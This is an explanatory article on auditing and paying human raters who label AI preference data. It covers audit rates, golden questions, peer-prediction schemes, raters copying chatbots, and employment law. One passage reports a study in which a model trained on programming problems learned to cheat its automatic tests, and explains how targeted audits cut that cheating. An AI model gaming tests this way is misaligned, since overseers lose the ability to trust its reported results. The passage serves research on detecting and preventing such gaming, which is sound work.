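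The scheme checks "good" reports less often because "good" is the best lazy guess, matching the assistant 74% of the time. Under this contract, students can earn money only when their reports are checked, so checking "good" reports less often makes guessing "good" less attractive.

A labelling contract may instead let raters keep their pay unless an audit goes against them. If the peer-grading scheme fined students for a mismatch instead of rewarding a match, the same calculation would swap the two audit probabilities, and the scheme would check 29% of "good" reports and 10% of "poor" ones. Because a check could now lead to a fine rather than a reward, the scheme would check "good" more often, since it is the more tempting guess, much as an efficient tax authority audits low reported incomes.

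Varying the audit probability saves nothing when both reports are equally common. If the company shuffles which answer appears on the left, "left" and "right" are equally common, so to save anything it has to classify labels some other way, such as by whether the rater chose the longer answer. Estornell and Das (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study people who misreport facts about themselves to get a score above a threshold. The best policy in that setting is to give everyone who could gain by lying the same chance of being audited. Any rater can gain by guessing, so for labelling this again means uniform random audits.

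The company can also vary the audit rate between raters. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies agents who lose all future benefits if an audit catches them lying, and points out that a fixed audit rate wastes checks on those with a lot to lose. Suppose care costs a rater 40 cents a label, careless labels are wrong half the time, audits are always right and the company drops any rater who fails one. The company then needs to audit one label in 2,500 from a rater who values their future work at $2,000, and one in 25 from a rater who is about to leave and values it at $20.

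### What makes a preference label suspicious

One obvious way to choose labels to audit is to pick those that disagree with a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this signal to clean a very large collection of existing preference pairs. It kept a pair without further checks if its best reward model agreed with the original label, and otherwise had other language models judge the pair again. In an earlier version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. This filtering stage involved no paid raters, however, so nobody had a reason to change their behaviour in response to the rule.

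Speed is another possible signal. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes a dataset about how long events last, for which workers had to spend at least five seconds on each task. This rule excludes the fastest clicking, but a rater who knows about it can get around it by waiting.

Above that minimum, speed is hard to interpret. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that people often answer faster when their preference is stronger, and that typical speeds differ between raters and tasks. Auditing the fastest labels could therefore select the easiest pairs or the fastest readers. Comparing each rater with their own usual pace partly corrects for this. But when Kaufmann and colleagues did so with MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, response times were not a useful measure of preference strength, perhaps because raters also had to fill in several other fields.

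A company can also use weak explanations to decide what to audit. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a language model flagged vague explanations, people reviewed the raters whose explanations it often flagged, and the project deleted all the work of raters it confirmed as poor. This lets reviewers focus where they are most likely to find poor work. But a good explanation is weak evidence that the rater chose carefully, as Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed.

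### Teaching raters to agree with the model

If the company audits only labels that contradict its reward model, and an audit can only cost a rater money, the safest choice is always to agree with the model. Raters may be able to predict the model's choices by asking a chatbot or by noticing which of their labels are audited.

Suppose the model picks the better answer in 75% of pairs, audits are always right, careful labelling costs a rater 40 cents a label, and the stake is $20. If the company audits only labels that disagree with the model, a rater who copies the model saves 40 cents a label and never faces an audit. To deter copying, the company has to audit 8% of the labels that agree with the model, because only a quarter of a copier's labels would be wrong. To deter a rater from always contradicting the model, it needs to audit only 2.7% of the labels that disagree. The labels that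 look least suspicious therefore need three times the audit rate. With careful raters, the company would audit 6.7% of labels on average, only slightly fewer than if it audited 8% of all labels.

Noisy audits give careful raters a reason to conform too. Suppose a rater disagrees with the model and expects the auditor to side with the rater 60% of the time. A rater who reports the disagreement and is audited has a 40% chance of losing the stake, while one who agrees with the model risks nothing. If raters conform, the company would lose the labels that could have corrected the model's mistakes, and a rising agreement rate would make the model look better than it is.

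Replacing the penalty with a bonus reverses the bias. If the company audits only labels that contradict the model, and raters can earn the bonus only when an audit supports their label, raters gain by contradicting the model.

Targeted audits have worked well in training AI models. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on programming problems scored by an automatic test that the model had learned to cheat. They ran a stronger test on a third of the answers that passed. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Training rewards cheating most when few of the other answers pass, so they started with the problems with the fewest passing answers. Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten training steps in all three runs. When problems were audited in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, the model still cheated on 36% to 52% of answers,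 and about twice as many audits were used.

The size of the penalty mattered too. When a detected cheat scored the same as an ordinary failure, auditing the eight problems with the fewest passes left cheating in 46% of answers, no better than the 42% left by auditing eight at random. With the heavier penalty, the same targeting cut the figure to 0.04%. Unlike these models, raters can respond to the audits they expect as well as to those that happen. But the signal Li and colleagues used would make sense for raters too, because it targets the cases where there is most to gain from cheating.

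### Choosing golden questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues give two criteria for a golden question. It should have a clear answer, because a close comparison reveals little about how careful a rater is. It should also look like the other questions, so that the rater treats it the same way.

They find candidates with a reward model. If the model gives one answer a probability p of being preferred, its certainty about the pair is

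2 × |p − 1/2|.

A pair with a score gap of 1 has p = 0.73 and a certainty of 0.46, while a pair with a gap of 5 has a certainty of 0.99. The company takes the most certain pairs from the data it already wants labelled, so the format stays the same, and experts can then remove any bad pairs. In most of the six preference datasets that Liu, Cai and colleagues examined, the model's choice matched the recorded label on more than 90% of its most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest using between a few dozen and a hundred questions.

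Golden questions have clear answers, so each one reveals far more about a rater's care than a random audit does. But the criteria of clarity and typicality conflict, because the clearest pairs are not typical. The company has also picked questions that are easy for a model, so a rater who pastes everything into a chatbot will probably pass.

### The Prolific experiment

Many projects test raters more crudely, by telling them which option to pick. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three such instructions in every 30 posts and excluded the labels of anyone who failed to follow two of them. These instructions have clear right answers, but any rater who reads them can tell they are tests.

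Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of test with 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For 45 people, the tests were unmarked golden questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which answer to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the other seven pairs between people who got both tests right and people who missed at least one.

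| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of test separated better raters from worse ones. The real golden questions did so by a wider margin, but the evidence for that difference is weak. With seven pairs per person and 45 people per group, chance could easily change the difference between the two gaps by about six points, and the observed difference is 4.1. The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the experiment does not show whether raters who pass are also more careful on close calls.

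The researchers offered all 90 people the same bonus of half their base pay for getting both tests right. The results therefore show that golden questions can sort raters, but they don't show that the bonus made anyone more careful.

### Tests that raters can recognise

Golden questions are cheap because the company can give the same ones to many raters. But Checco, Bates and Demartini show in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that colluding workers can learn to recognise a small set that a company keeps reusing.

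If the company draws its audits at random after a rater submits a batch, raters cannot tell which labels will be checked, even if they pool everything they know about past audits. Random audits cost more than golden questions because a checker must make a new judgement for each one, and the company has to hold back some of the pay until the audits are finished. A company could reduce the cost by screening new raters with golden questions and using random audits to set the pay of those who pass.

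## Scoring raters against each other, and raters who are not independent

Every audit takes a checker's time. Where several raters label the same pair, the company could instead pay them for agreeing with one another. Schemes of this kind, known as peer prediction, need no trusted checker and can score every label, so they might seem able to replace audits.

### Paying raters to agree

The simplest scheme pays a rater whenever their label matches another rater's label for the same pair. If g = 0.5, two careful raters match 75% of the time. But two raters who always click the left-hand answer match every time, so they earn more than careful raters without doing any work.

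Dasgupta and Ghosh's *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* introduced a payment that removes this advantage. A rater earns a bonus for matching a peer's label on the same pair and pays an equal penalty for matching the peer's label on a different pair. If the company shuffles which answer appears on the left, careful raters match on 75% of shared pairs and 50% of different ones, for an average score of 0.25. Raters who always click left match every time on both, so the bonus and the penalty cancel.

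In the coin-flip model, a rater with commitment η₁ whose peer has commitment η₂ gets an average score of

η₁η₂g/2.

Random audits give the same expression, with the audit probability a in place of η₂. Comparing a rater with a peer who takes care on 20% of labels therefore motivates the rater about as strongly as a 20% audit rate with the same bonus.

Raters therefore gain from taking care only if their peers take care often enough. Suppose care costs a rater 40 cents a label and the company pays $3.20 times the score. If the peer is always careful, care raises the rater's average pay by 80 cents a label. If the peer is careful on less than half of the labels, care raises it by less than 40 cents, and the rater does better to guess. It is an equilibrium for everyone to take care, meaning that nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to guess.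 A bigger bonus won't get raters out of the guessing equilibrium, because a careful rater among guessers still scores zero on average.

Gao and colleagues cite three peer prediction experiments in which people reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers.

A rater may also find one answer slightly better or much better than another, but can report only which one is better. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that most equilibria of several well-known schemes disappear when opinions vary in strength but reports are binary. They use this result to design a more robust scheme.

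### A shortcut that everyone can see

Students in Gao and colleagues' peer-grading model can defeat the bonus-and-penalty scheme too if they grade on a signal that takes no effort to observe, such as an essay's length, because they all see the same signal.

For preference labels, the free signal might be which answer is longer. Raters who all choose the longer answer match on every pair they share. They also match half the time when comparing labels from different pairs, because the company shuffles the answers' positions. Their average score is 0.5, twice what careful raters earn.

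A company can neutralise this shortcut by recording labels as "longer" or "shorter" instead of "left" or "right". Raters who always choose the longer answer then match even when they label different pairs, so they score zero. This only works if the company knows which shortcut the raters are using.

Gao and colleagues prove that no general scheme avoids the problem if it computes pay only from raters' reports, without advance knowledge of how their information is distributed. If a signal that takes no effort to observe produces exactly the same pattern of agreement as careful judgement, the company cannot tell the two apart. It therefore pays the same for both, and raters who use the effortless signal save themselves the work.

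Audits can distinguish careful raters from raters who just pick the longer answer, because the auditor's judgement is tied to quality. If the company pays a fixed amount for unaudited labels, the lowest workable audit rate is, as before, the cost of care divided by the extra reward that care earns on an audited label. Suppose the company pays $8 for a match with the auditor, careful raters match 75% of the time, and raters who pick the longer answer match 60% of the time. Care then earns an average of $1.20 more per audited label, so if it costs 40 cents per label, the company must audit at least a third of the labels.

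The audit problem gets worse if the company replaces the fixed payment on unaudited labels with $2 for matching a peer. If everyone else chooses the longer answer, a rater who switches to careful judgement still gains $1.20 on each audited label, but loses an average of 80 cents on each unaudited one by matching peers less often. Switching is worthwhile only if the company audits at least 60% of labels. The company could instead leave the lazy equilibrium in place and just make the honest one pay better, but that still takes an audit rate of 53%.

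Gao and colleagues prove that audits alone never need a higher audit rate than a mixture of audits and peer prediction, provided that raters would prefer to report the free signal if there were no audits and careful rating took no effort. They also show that, under mild conditions, raters would have this preference in every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of. Audits alone also have the advantage that a rater does better by being careful whatever other raters do.

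Scoring raters against their peers can be useful if audits keep some of the peers honest. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 scheme that arranges student graders in layers. The teacher audits the top layer, and peer prediction motivates the layers below. Honest grading is the only equilibrium if the top layer has enough at stake, but every student must know which layer they are in.

### Peer scores as a substitute for a 20% audit

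Xu and colleagues reject the general conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate each scheme by its spot-check equivalence, which is the share of tasks an employer with access to the right answers would have to check at random to motivate workers equally well. The measure runs from 0, which is no better than paying at random, to 1, which is as good as checking every task.

Their approach builds on *High-Effort Crowds* (Zhang and Schoenebeck, 2023), in which workers choose any level of effort and are paid by rank. Linear pay, a fixed amount per point scored, can be very expensive in this setting. Suppose full effort costs a worker $10 and earns an average score of 10, while 90% effort costs $9 and earns 9.9. The last tenth of effort costs the worker $1 but adds only 0.1 points, so the employer must pay $10 a point, or $100 in all, to make it worthwhile. The employer could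 subtract $90 from everyone's pay, but a worker who scored zero would then owe $90, which limited liability forbids.

A tournament can cost much less, because even a small drop in score can lower a worker's rank. But it may also reward gambling, since workers can improve their chance of first prize with a dishonest strategy that lowers their score on average but makes it more variable. Zhang and Schoenebeck add random noise to the scores to remove this incentive. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scores that keep honesty optimal under non-linear pay, and compares the budgets they require.

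Xu and colleagues report that Zhang and Schoenebeck found peer scores to be about as sensitive to effort as random checks on 20% of tasks, provided workers were already making a reasonable effort. Xu and colleagues also simulated 50 workers each labelling 50 tasks, with accuracy rates taken from a real Mechanical Turk dataset. At 60% effort, paying for simple agreement did better than checking 60% of tasks, and several schemes that correct for chance agreement did slightly worse than checking 50%. At low effort, peer scores were of little use, as one would expect from the formula η₁η₂g/2.

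The two groups reach different conclusions because their assumptions differ. Gao and colleagues fix the reward for an audited label and add up payments label by label. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger reward could make the required audit rate as low as the company liked, and that tournaments usually get more effort for the same money.

The most important difference is how careless raters behave. In Gao and colleagues' model, they all see the same effortless signal and agree perfectly, whereas in the simulations they guess independently, so carelessness always lowers agreement. Xu and colleagues object that the earlier proof assumes peer scores are worthless, because it applies only where raters would prefer the effortless signal even if care took no effort. They accept that low-effort signals are still a serious problem, such as when raters judge answers by how authoritative they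 sound instead of whether they are true.

The simulations also assume honest reporting. They look for an effort level from which no worker gains by a small change, and don't test whether all the workers would be better off if they took a shortcut. The 20% figure is therefore relevant to a company whose raters already work carefully and independently. It doesn't apply if they all start choosing the longer answer, and simple agreement, which did best in the simulations, is the scheme most vulnerable to that.

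### A scheme designed for comparisons

Earlier schemes that score raters across many tasks treat the tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons are linked. Someone who prefers A to B has some reason to expect A to do better than B against a third answer too. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases its payments on this link.

For a rater who compares a with a′, the company finds a third answer, a″, and two more raters. One has compared a″ with a′, and the other has compared a″ with a. Write each label as +1 if the rater prefers the answer named first and −1 otherwise. The first rater's payment is

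s(a, a′) × s(a″, a′) − s(a, a′) × s(a″, a).

The rater gains by agreeing with the rater of (a″, a′) and loses by agreeing with the rater of (a″, a). If each unit is worth 50 cents, the rater in effect earns $1 if the chosen answer beats a″ and pays $1 if the rejected answer beats a″.

For example, one rater prefers A to B, a second prefers C to B, and a third prefers A to C. The first rater earns $1 because the chosen answer, A, beat C and the rejected answer, B, did not. The first rater would have lost $1 by choosing B. If C had beaten both answers or lost to both, the payment would have been zero.

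Suppose the three answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0, in an order the raters don't know. When a careful rater prefers A to B, A beats C 58% of the time and B beats C 42% of the time. On average, a rater therefore earns 16 cents for an honest label, loses 16 cents for a reversed one, and earns nothing for a coin flip.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule pays more. But their model leaves out shortcuts, because each rater has only one opinion to report. If everyone chooses the longer answer, the payment is $1 when C's length falls between the other two, and zero otherwise. With lengths in random order, that happens a third of the time, so the shortcut earns 33 cents on average, about twice as much as honesty.

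Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people selected for their similar backgrounds. Over 75% would have received a positive average payment for their real preferences, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Someone who answered at random while the others were honest would also have earned less than by answering honestly.

A second test used a related scheme for social networks, which pays people for agreeing with a friend and charges them for agreeing with someone who is not a friend. The data covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. On the question of whether they listened to Lady Gaga, more than 76% would have received a positive payment for an honest answer, and the average payment was 0.37. The average payment for random answers was close to zero.

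Nobody in either dataset was working for these payments, so the tests show that real preferences score better than noise, but not that the payments would make anyone more careful. The model also leaves out the effort that careful rating takes, and assumes that raters have similar tastes. Where opinion is polarised, a rater whose payment depends on two people who hold the opposite view may gain by misreporting. A company would need at least three answers to each prompt, and up to six times as many comparisons as it would otherwise collect.

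### Shared accounts and shared answers

The schemes considered so far treat each account as one person who judges alone. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training work, where owners of American or European accounts hire people elsewhere to do the tasks and split the pay.

A bonus gives less incentive for care when the pay is split. With g = 0.5, a $20 bonus and an 8% audit rate, care raises the average bonus by 40 cents a label, which is exactly the value the rater puts on the effort. A hired worker who keeps half of the bonus gains only 20 cents from care, so the company would have to double the audit rate unless the worker values the effort at less than the rater does.

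Raters who receive the same pairs can also share answers, with one reading and the others copying. An audit can't detect this, because a copy of a careful label matches the auditor's label as often as the original does. If five raters do this, the company pays for five opinions but gets only one. It may notice that the labels agree too often. If 73% of people prefer A, five independent raters will be unanimous only 21% of the time.

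| Scheme | Several people use one account | Raters share answers | Raters use the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Each person has less at stake | Copies of careful labels pass as often as the originals | Copying pays if the AI matches the auditor often enough |
| Repeated pairs | Careful people may contradict each other | A shared list of answers makes repeats match | A stable AI gives the same answer twice |
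| Golden questions | A pass may reflect only one person's work | Raters can learn which pairs are tests | The AI will probably pass, because the answers are clear |
| Peer scores | Someone who controls two accounts can make them match | Copies always match | Copies match more often than careful labels |

### When an AI matches the auditor as well as a person does

Let a careful rater match the auditor at rate (1 + g)/2, and let an AI match at rate (1 + h)/2. Copying the AI costs the rater almost nothing. Care then raises the average bonus by only ab(g − h)/2, so the company must audit each label with probability at least

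a = 2e/((g − h)b).

With g = 0.5, a $20 bonus and a 40-cent cost of care, the company has to audit 8% of labels if the AI does no better than a coin flip. This rises to 13% if the AI matches the auditor 60% of the time, 40% if it matches 70% of the time, and 100% if it matches 73% of the time. At 75%, the AI does as well as a careful rater, so no audit rate or bonus can make care profitable.

A more complex pay rule based on the same audit results would not help. A copier and a careful rater now have the same odds of any given number of matches, so any rule that counts matches pays them the same on average, and the copier does less work. Even if the AI matches the auditor more often than people do, rewarding a 75% match rate over a higher one would not work, because a rater whose AI matches 80% of the time can lower the rate to 75% by flipping a coin on one label in six.

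An AI has this effect under perfect audits only if it is never wrong, but under noisy audits it only has to match the auditor as often as another person would, which is not difficult on questions of taste. If people disagree about a pair but one answer is more popular, an AI that always picks the popular answer is more likely to match the auditor than a careful rater is. Copying the AI would erase minority preferences from the labels, just as guessing the auditor's choice does.

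There is evidence that AI systems have reached this point on some tasks. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, studied 10,461 preference comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. GPT-4's labels shared more information with the human labels than the two experts' labels shared with each other.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in text annotation. Agreement between language models and human annotators closely tracked agreement among the annotators, while 165 US crowd workers agreed with the annotators less often. If the company's auditors had resembled those annotators, a crowd worker paid for agreeing with the auditors would have earned more by copying a model. Text annotation differs from preference labelling, though, and some of the crowd workers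 may have been careless.

### Scoring what raters add to an AI

The company can avoid this problem only by using information besides whether a rater matches the auditor. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, it labels the pairs with its own AI and groups them by the AI's choice. Within each group, it scores raters by how often they match a peer on the same pair, minus how often they match a peer on different pairs. A rater who copies the same AI gives nearly the same answer to every pair in a group, so the two rates are almost equal and the score is close to zero.

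Careful raters score above zero if they tend to disagree with the AI on the same pairs. Suppose the AI chose the left-hand answer for every pair in a group, and 95% of people agree with it on half of the pairs and 51% on the other half. Two careful raters match on 70% of shared pairs and 61% of different ones, so they score about 0.1. If the agreement rate were instead 73% on every pair, careful raters would score zero, because their labels would share no information beyond the AI's choice.

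To test the scheme on preference data, Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or almost always gave the most common label. Under the scheme, a genuine rater outscored a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% under the best standard method. With some mixtures of cheats, the standard methods ranked genuine raters below the cheats more often than above them.

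The scheme works best when the company and the cheating raters use the same model, because labels from different models stay correlated in ways that the company's own labels don't capture. The scheme is designed to catch raters who just copy or guess. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may take many audits to catch raters who form an opinion and then blend it with the AI's.

The tests used GPT-4 and four weaker models, so the result may not hold for current systems. Because a cheat still outscores a genuine rater 15% of the time, the score is better suited to choosing whom to audit than to docking pay.

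### How many raters use AI

Most measurements of crowd workers' AI use come from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them to answer open-ended questions.

Keystroke records give a lower figure. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed data from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted answers that they had apparently pasted in or could not have typed. These participants outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a bonus for good answers might well have paid them more. They were also more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant,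 which may indicate shared or proxy accounts.

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced written answers, 44 had noticed AI use, and 14 of those 44 had seen suspiciously similar answers from different workers. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

Fully automated respondents seem to be less common. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found very little sign of AI agents on nearly all survey platforms. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where 16% of the data looked automated, probably because of old-fashioned scripts rather than AI agents.

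*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of a summarising task. Asking workers not to use language models and showing the text as an image, which prevented copying and pasting, significantly reduced their use. Models that can read images have since made the second measure easier to get around.

Evidence on professional raters is more anecdotal. Futurism reports that contributors to a Scale AI programme for training Google's models submitted gibberish and GPT-generated reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many still got paid. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught.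 Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately removes confirmed users. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

None of these sources gives the share of preference labels that come from an AI, which would be hard to measure. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are unreliable according to their instructions. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Wording and punctuation help only when raters also write comments. Without comments, reviewers can check only speed, and raters can hide fast work by waiting before they submit.

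## Limits on what can be withheld and on the promise to audit

Four audits can keep a rater careful over a batch of 1,000 labels only if the rater could lose the pay for the whole batch and believes that the audits will happen. Employment law limits how much the rater can lose. The promise to audit is also hard to believe, because if all the raters are careful, the audits find nothing and the company could save money by skipping them.

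### What the law lets a company withhold

In the United States, how much pay can be withheld from a rater depends largely on whether the rater is an employee, because federal minimum-wage law covers employees and not independent contractors. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Free and clear payment; kickbacks* (2025) repeats a federal rule that wages count as paid only if the employer pays them "finally and unconditionally or free and clear". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonovertime workweeks* makes deductions for tools and similar items illegal if they take pay below the minimum wage. A deduction for failed audits would very probably be subject to the same limit.

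Suppose a careful rater takes five hours to label a batch of 100 comparisons and is paid $100, and the minimum wage is $15 an hour. The rater must keep $75, so an audit can cost them at most $25.

The floor depends on hours worked, so the company would owe only 50 cents to someone who clicked through the batch in two minutes. But it would have to show that the work took two minutes, and a rater can leave the page open all afternoon. This gives companies a reason to monitor raters closely, which also causes legal trouble. According to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (2026), the privacy group noyb is filing complaints about how Scale AI's platform Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers.

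A contract can put all of a contractor's pay at risk, but workers are challenging the labelling industry's use of contractors. Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, sued the company in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), his complaint alleged that Scale AI promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used an algorithm to reduce or deny pay when tasks ran over time. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and a San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a similar case against Surge AI.

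California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things, including that the worker is free from its control and does work outside its usual business. A company that writes the rating guidelines, checks labels against them and docks pay for failures is arguably controlling the work. A strict audit contract could therefore help to get contractors reclassified as employees, whose pay the company can't reduce as freely. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) has issued a new federal test, effective in January 2027, which also makes control one of two core factors but leaves stricter state tests in place.

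These cases concern worker status, hours and time limits. They don't settle whether a company may withhold pay after a failed quality audit.

### The European rules on refusing payment

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, deals with refusals of payment more directly. It covers companies that organise paid work at a client's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or help make decisions about them. Labelling vendors that evaluate raters with software appear to fit this definition if the raters work in the EU, wherever the vendors are based.

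Under the directive, a platform must tell workers in writing, by their first working day, the grounds on which its systems may refuse payment. If it refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or offer compensation. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees. They apply to any decision that an automated system takes or supports, which would probably include pay that software calculates from a human checker's results.

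A company can therefore still withhold pay after a failed audit, but it has to explain each refusal and be ready to defend it. It must also disclose the main parameters its systems use, which does little harm to random audits but could weaken audits based on suspicion.

The directive also presumes that workers are employees where the facts indicate direction and control, in which case any national minimum wage would apply. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). In the other member states, raters will mostly have to wait for national laws before they can rely on these rights against a company.

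### When only a bonus is at risk

A company can avoid some of these problems by guaranteeing most of the pay and putting only a bonus at risk. The table uses the earlier batch formula with the bonus in place of the full pay. It assumes that audits are always right, that careless labels are coin flips and that a single failed audit costs the rater the whole bonus. In a batch of 100 labels, each audit adds one percentage point to the audit rate.

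| Cost of care, as a share of pay | Audits if all pay is at risk | Audits if 20% is at risk | Audits if 10% is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 15% | 1 | 2 | Impossible |
| 19% | 1 | 5 | Impossible |
| 40% | 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 90% | 4 | Impossible | Impossible |

The table marks a case "impossible" when guessing saves the rater more than the company can withhold. If care costs the rater 40 cents a label, guessing on 100 labels saves $40, so even the certain loss of a $20 bonus would not deter it. The very small audit counts are sufficient only when care is cheap.

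They also depend on the rater losing the whole batch's bonus after one failed audit. If the rater lost only the bonus on that label, and the extra effort of labelling carefully were equivalent to 5% of the pay, the company would have to audit half of all labels at a 20% bonus and every label at a 10% bonus.

Noisy audits weaken the incentive further. If g = 0.5 and the bonus is proportional to the agreement rate, care earns the rater an extra quarter of the bonus on average. With a bonus of 20% of pay, that is only 5% of pay, however many labels the company audits. Paying the bonus only above a threshold agreement rate can strengthen the incentive, but no pay rule can make care worthwhile when it costs the rater more than the whole bonus.

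The company could instead offer a bigger bonus on top of the minimum wage. In the example where the minimum wage is $75 and care costs $40 a batch, the bonus would have to be $42.67 with four perfect audits. The batch would then cost $117.67 instead of $100, not counting the audits.

### Losing the job instead of the pay

A company that can't take back much pay can still stop offering work. A rater who is removed loses the difference in value between this job and their next-best option, multiplied by the time the job would have lasted.

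Suppose a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, labelling carefully costs them 40 cents a label, and the job is worth $100 a week more to them than their best alternative. Guessing for a week saves them $400. With ten weeks left on the project, being removed costs them $1,000. One perfect audit a week catches a guesser half the time, so guessing loses them $500 on average, which is enough to deter it. With five weeks left, removal costs $500, and the company needs three audits a week. With three weeks left, removal costs only $300, which is less than guessing saves, so no number of audits can deter it.

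In the final week, the rater has no future work to lose. Raters also have less to lose when future work is uncertain. King & Siegel report that McKinney's complaint alleged Scale AI moved workers to lower-paying projects without notice. Raters who expect this have less reason to protect their place.

Removal is also a weak threat if raters can easily come back. If a replacement account sells for $150 on the black market, a removed rater loses only about $150 plus any time spent waiting for work, even on a project that will last for years. The European Union limits companies' ability to recognise returning raters by their faces, because it bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to establish a worker's identity by comparing their biometric data with a database.

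Mistakes are a bigger problem for removal than for small bonuses. At g = 0.5, the company can tell a careful rater from a coin-flipper with 38 audits and a 5% chance of error each way. If it ran this test every week and removed everyone who failed, it would lose 93% of its careful raters within a year. Auditing each rater about 75 times a week would cut the chance of wrongly removing a careful rater to 0.1% a week, or 5% a year, while still missing 5% of coin-flippers.

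Wrongful removals also weaken the threat. A careful rater who faces a 5% weekly risk can expect the job to last about 20 weeks, so at $100 a week it is worth at most $2,000. Raters who know about the risk will also want more pay. If removal would cost a rater $1,000 while they look for other work, the 5% risk costs them an average of $50 a week, or 5 cents a label, and raters who dislike risk would want more.

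Evidence from other platforms suggests that wrongful removal is common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. In related research across a dozen countries, drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. A rater who fears removal has a similar reason to report whatever the auditor is likely to choose.

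Regulators have also begun to punish automated removals. Simet and Bacciarelli report that the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for removing drivers automatically. The EU directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

### When the rater disputes the result

An audit can support a payment only if a third party, such as a judge or an arbitrator, could accept its result. Economists call such a result contractible. If a rater preferred an answer with the wrong date, an outsider can look up the date. But an outsider has nothing to look up when the rater liked the blunter of two good answers and the auditor liked the gentler one, so a clause that docks pay for "wrong" labels would be hard to defend in that case.

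If the company pays a bonus when a rater's label matches the label an auditor chose, an arbitrator can confirm that the two labels differ without deciding which answer is better. But the company saves money whenever they differ, so the arbitrator may want to know who chose the auditor and whether the auditor had seen the rater's label. The company could remove this conflict of interest by dividing a fixed bonus pool among raters according to their results, because the total would not depend on how many audits failed.

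Raters will also want to appeal. Suppose the company sends each disputed label to a third judge, and the rater, auditor and third judge all come from the same population. When a careful rater and the auditor disagree, the third judge sides with the rater half the time. A rater who flips a coin wins only 25% of appeals at g = 0.5, because the third judge tends to agree with the auditor.

With appeals, a careful rater therefore earns the bonus on 87.5% of audited labels instead of 75%, and a coin-flipper earns it on 62.5% instead of 50%. The gap is 25 points either way, so appeals don't change the incentive to take care.

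Appeals can cost a lot, though. If the company audits 8% of 1,000 labels, it runs 80 audits, which cost $240 at $3 each. A careful rater disagrees with about 20 of the results and has every reason to appeal them all. If a third judgement and a written reply cost $10 per appeal, the appeals cost $200, and the ten that succeed add another $200 in bonuses at $20 each.

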